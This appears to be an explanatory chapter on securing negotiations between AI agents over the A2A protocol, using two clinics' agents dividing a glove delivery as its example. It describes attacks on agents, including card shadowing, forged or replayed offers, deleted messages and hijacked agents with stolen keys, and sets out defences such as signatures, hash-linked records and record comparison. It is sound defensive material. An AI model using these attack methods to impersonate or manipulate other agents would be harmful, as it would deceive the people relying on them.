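A client reads an agent's card before it has any other reason to trust that agent, so the card is a good target for tampering. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, describes how someone who alters a card could redirect requests to another computer or remove a login requirement. AG2 neither signs cards nor checks signatures unless a developer turns on each option.

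*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a method called shadowing, in which an impostor copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address. In the glove deal, the competing buyer could publish a copy of the second clinic's card that pointed to its own agent. The first clinic's agent would then hold a properly encrypted, authenticated conversation with the impostor.

A signed card can still come from an impostor. To check the signature, the client puts the card into a standard format, so that harmless differences in spacing don't matter, and tests the signature with the provider's public key. But the signature's header can contain the web address where the client should get that key. An impostor can therefore sign a fake card with its own key, point the client to that key, and pass the check. As Ghumare explains, the client still has to decide whether it wants to deal with the organisation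 behind the key. For a partner it already knows, the safest method is to store the right key in advance.

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* also lists poorly implemented authentication and weak credential checks among A2A's main risks. These are warnings, and Ghumare does not describe a specific attack on an A2A system. The impersonations documented on other platforms were simpler. An impostor fooled Ash with a copied display name, and Moltbook exposed keys that would have let anyone post as its agents. A similar leak would be dangerous in A2A too, because the specification's examples use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

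### The person behind the agent

Even when both agents are who they claim to be, the recipient may not know whose wishes a message expresses. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, had this problem when they moved parts of their in-house assistant onto A2A. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for someone else to check it. Despite these gaps, Eon would choose A2A again.

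Both gaps matter in a dispute. Suppose the second clinic's agent announces that it is taking the whole delivery. The first clinic's agent would respond differently if it knew whether a manager had ordered this, another agent had suggested it, or a forged stock report had prompted it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is mainly for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, not for connecting agents to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes a new version, dated 28 July 2026, that no longer opens a session before work begins. This leaves attackers no session to take over, but they can still use stolen credentials, and each request has to carry proof of its origin. The agents also have to supply any record of who said what, and in what order.

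Payments need stronger proof of what a person wanted. Ghumare notes that Google Cloud and PayPal are developing payment authorisation as a separate layer alongside A2A. If a clinic's manager signed an approval for 500 boxes at a set price, a supplier could check that an order stayed within those limits. A competing buyer who hijacked the clinic's agent could not use that approval to buy the whole delivery. But the approval would cover only purchases, so it would not stop the hijacked agent from insulting a partner or emptying a store the clinic had already paid for.

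### Four signed offers

Suppose the two clinics are dividing a delivery of 1,000 boxes. The second clinic's agent sends four offers, starting with a demand for 700 boxes and ending with an even split. It numbers and signs each offer and includes a hash of the previous one. A hash is a short value computed from a message, and changing the message changes the value.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which its designers built to make it impractical to find two messages with the same fingerprint. A much weaker function is enough to show the idea. If offer *n* asks for *b*ₙ boxes, let its fingerprint be

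*f*ₙ = (31*f*ₙ₋₁ + *b*ₙ + *n*) mod 997,

where "mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997, and *f*₀ is 0.

| Offer | Boxes the second clinic would take | Fingerprint of the previous offer | Fingerprint of this offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0 | 701 |
| 2 | 600 | 701 | 399 |
| 3 | 550 | 399 | 958 |
| 4 | 500 | 958 | 292 |

An outsider can make this fairly friendly negotiation look hostile, often using only genuine messages:

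| What the outsider does | How it looks to an agent that checks nothing | What the checks show |
|---|---|---|
| Forges a fifth offer, for 1,000 boxes | The second clinic now wants everything | The signature is invalid |
| Changes 500 to 900 in offer 4 | It has abandoned the compromise | The signature is invalid |
| Replays offer 1 after offer 4 | It has gone back to its first demand | The signature is valid, but offer 1 has already arrived |
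| Delivers offer 4 before offer 3 | It has raised its demand from 500 to 550 | The numbers give the right order |
| Deletes offer 3 | It has suddenly dropped from 600 to 500 | The numbers skip from 2 to 4, and offer 4 contains 958 instead of 399 |
| Deletes offer 4 | It refuses to go below 550 | Nothing is wrong so far |

A third party can delete the last offer unnoticed because no later message reveals the gap. The recipient can't tell a deleted offer from one the other agent never sent.

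Each offer also needs a signed label identifying its negotiation. Otherwise an outsider could save offer 1 from last month's negotiation and use it to open this month's, where its number and signature would both look right.

Signatures and numbers alone would catch most of these tricks. The fingerprints matter when someone who has the signing key tries to change an earlier offer. Suppose the second clinic's agent later produces a newly signed version of offer 2 that asks for 650 boxes. The fingerprint of offer 2 would become 449 and that of offer 3 would become 514, but the signed offer 4 records offer 3's fingerprint as 958. The mismatch reveals the change because the agent committed itself to all the earlier offers when it signed offer 4.

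### Comparing records before retaliating

A linked record also gives two agents a quick way to check an apparent betrayal. Suppose the first clinic's agent receives a message that seems hostile. It could respond like this:

1. It postpones anything it can't undo, but it may protect itself in the meantime by reserving its own half of the store.
2. It checks the message's signature, number and fingerprint.
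3. It contacts the second clinic's agent using an address and key that it had before the dispute, not ones from the suspicious message. Each agent sends a signed statement giving the number and fingerprint of its latest entry.
4. If the fingerprints differ, the agents find the first entry where their records part. They can compare the halfway point and keep halving the range, so a record of 1,000 entries takes at most 10 comparisons.
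5. If the records match and include the hostile message, the agent responds as its strategy dictates. If the other agent doesn't reply in time, it asks a person to decide.

In the example, both agents should report entry 4 and fingerprint 292. If the first clinic's agent reports entry 3 and fingerprint 958, the second clinic's agent can tell that offer 4 never arrived and send it again.

A2A supports only part of this procedure. A client can ask a server for its record of a task, but the server may have left some messages out. A server can also pause a task when it needs permission. The A2A Protocol specification gives the example of human approval before a destructive action. Agents would have to add the signed messages and linked fingerprints themselves.

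The benefit of checking depends on how the agent would otherwise respond. In the 100-round game between two tit-for-tat players, an early forgery lowered the deceived player's score by 47 points. If that player estimates a 5 percent chance that a reported defection is forged, a check that would expose the forgery is worth up to 0.05 × 47, or about 2.4 points.

With generous tit-for-tat, the falsely accused player bears the whole loss, so the player who could prevent the mistake has no selfish reason to run a check. The clinics would do better to agree on mandatory checks before either knows which of them an outsider will frame.

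Checks should also be quick, because a real cheat benefits from any delay. Suppose confirmation takes a whole round, so a tit-for-tat player copies the move from two rounds ago. The odd and even rounds then work like two separate games. If *w* is the chance of another round, the chance that either game continues is *w*² instead of *w*. Deterring defection requires *w*² ≥ 2/3 instead of *w* ≥ 2/3, so *w* must be at least 82 percent instead of 67 percent. Two clinics that order once a month can avoid this delay, since their agents could compare records in seconds.

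### When a valid signature misleads

A signature shows which key signed a message, but not who controlled the key. An outsider who hijacks an agent or steals its key can therefore send hostile messages with valid signatures. If the agent was hijacked, its records will also match the recipient's, because it did send the messages.

Signatures can even make a stolen key more useful to an outsider, because a hostile message that passes the check is more believable. Suppose that in any month there is a 1 percent chance that the second clinic's agent really turns hostile, a 1 percent chance that an outsider forges a hostile message in its name without the key, and a 0.1 percent chance that an outsider sends one with its stolen key. If the agents don't use signatures, a hostile message is genuine about 48 percent of the time. If they do, forgeries made without the key fail, and a hostile message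 that passes the check is genuine about 91 percent of the time.

An agent that retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure would ignore the unsigned message and act on the signed one. It would respond to real hostility, but about once every 1,000 months it would also punish an innocent partner whose key had been stolen. Owners can reduce this risk by keeping keys away from the agents that use them, replacing keys regularly and giving partners a fast way to learn that a key is no longer valid. A2A forbids using expired or revoked keys to verify cards.

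A signature doesn't show intent either. The second clinic's agent might sign a statement that it has "reserved" 1,000 boxes when it means only that it has asked for a quote. Reid and colleagues described this kind of misunderstanding over a data field. Authentication would only make the first clinic's agent more certain of the wrong reading.

Many of the events that start conflicts, such as an empty store, a deleted file or a sudden price cut, aren't messages and carry no signature. The store's owner could sign a record of who opened it, but the clinics would then have to trust the owner. In the earlier example, the storage company earned fees when a clinic hoarded gloves, so it had a reason to falsify that record. Investigators of cyberattacks face the same difficulty.

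### Why confirmation can never be certain

An outsider who can delete messages can keep two agents from ever being sure that they agree. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Two armies on opposite sides of a valley will win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. They can communicate only by sending messengers through the valley, where the enemy may capture them.

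If the first general proposes to attack at dawn, he can't attack until he knows the proposal arrived. The second general can confirm it, but then she can't attack until she knows her confirmation arrived. He could confirm the confirmation, and so on without end.

No cleverer exchange of messages can solve this. If some exchange guaranteed that the generals would always act together, and that they would attack when every message got through, there would be a shortest such exchange. The sender of its last message couldn't tell whether it arrived, and so would attack either way. The other general would then have to attack even if the message was lost, since otherwise one army would attack alone. The last message would therefore be unnecessary, and dropping it would leave a shorter exchange that still worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest. The only exception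 is an exchange with no messages, in which the generals agreed on the attack beforehand.

The clinics face this problem if each will pay into the joint order only when it is sure the other will too. Signatures don't help, because they can't prove that a message arrived. Sending more copies helps against accidental loss. If each copy has an independent 50 percent chance of getting lost, ten copies will all get lost less than once in 1,000 attempts. But an outsider who controls the connection can delete all ten.

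In practice, the clinics can make a failure to agree less dangerous. They could pay a trusted third party, such as a bank, which places the order only if both payments arrive by a deadline and otherwise returns the money. Neither clinic could then be left paying alone. They could also agree never to treat silence as evidence of betrayal, and to keep drawing their usual halves of the store if they lose contact. An outsider could still block the joint order by deleting messages, but it couldn't use the silence to provoke a conflict.

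This rule would need limits, because a dishonest clinic could pretend its messages were getting lost. If the clinics keep sharing the store during a silence but postpone new joint orders, neither has much to gain by faking a silence.

### Proposals for agent identity

Several proposals from 2026 would make it easier to check who an agent is or who is responsible for it. The *ARD Specification*, a standard for finding agents and tools online, includes rules for tying each entry to its publisher's authority and verifying the connection. This would give the victim of a troublesome agent a better chance of finding a company to complain to.

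*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document for a possible internet standard), focuses more on privacy. It proposes a card that reveals only what each reader needs to know. A registry issues the credentials. An agent could show a glove supplier that it has permission to place orders without revealing its other skills or addresses. It would also prove that it holds the key linked to its credentials, so a copied card would be useless on its own.

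The draft is also meant to keep observers from linking an agent's dealings in different places. This would help the clinics. If their agents had permanent public identities, a competing buyer could follow them from one marketplace to another, work out who the clinics bought from and when they were running low, and use that information to decide when to interfere.

But the same protection would help a troublemaker. An outsider caught lying on one marketplace could join another as a newcomer, and its victims couldn't tell that the same agent had deceived them all. Even a fully traceable system would miss an outsider who acted without a registered agent, for example by deleting messages on the network.

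As a compromise, a registry might let agents use different names in different places and reveal an agent's owner only after evidence of abuse. Everyone would have to trust the registry with a list of owners that competitors and governments might want to see. The registry would also need a high standard of evidence, because an outsider could forge signs of abuse to find out who owns an agent.

Linked records raise a smaller privacy problem, because an eavesdropper can sometimes work out an offer from the single fingerprint that two agents exchange to compare long histories. If the eavesdropper knows the earlier offers and the next one can only be a whole number of boxes from 0 to 1,000, it can compute the fingerprint of every possible offer and see which one matches. The agents can prevent this by adding a long random number, known only to them, to each offer.
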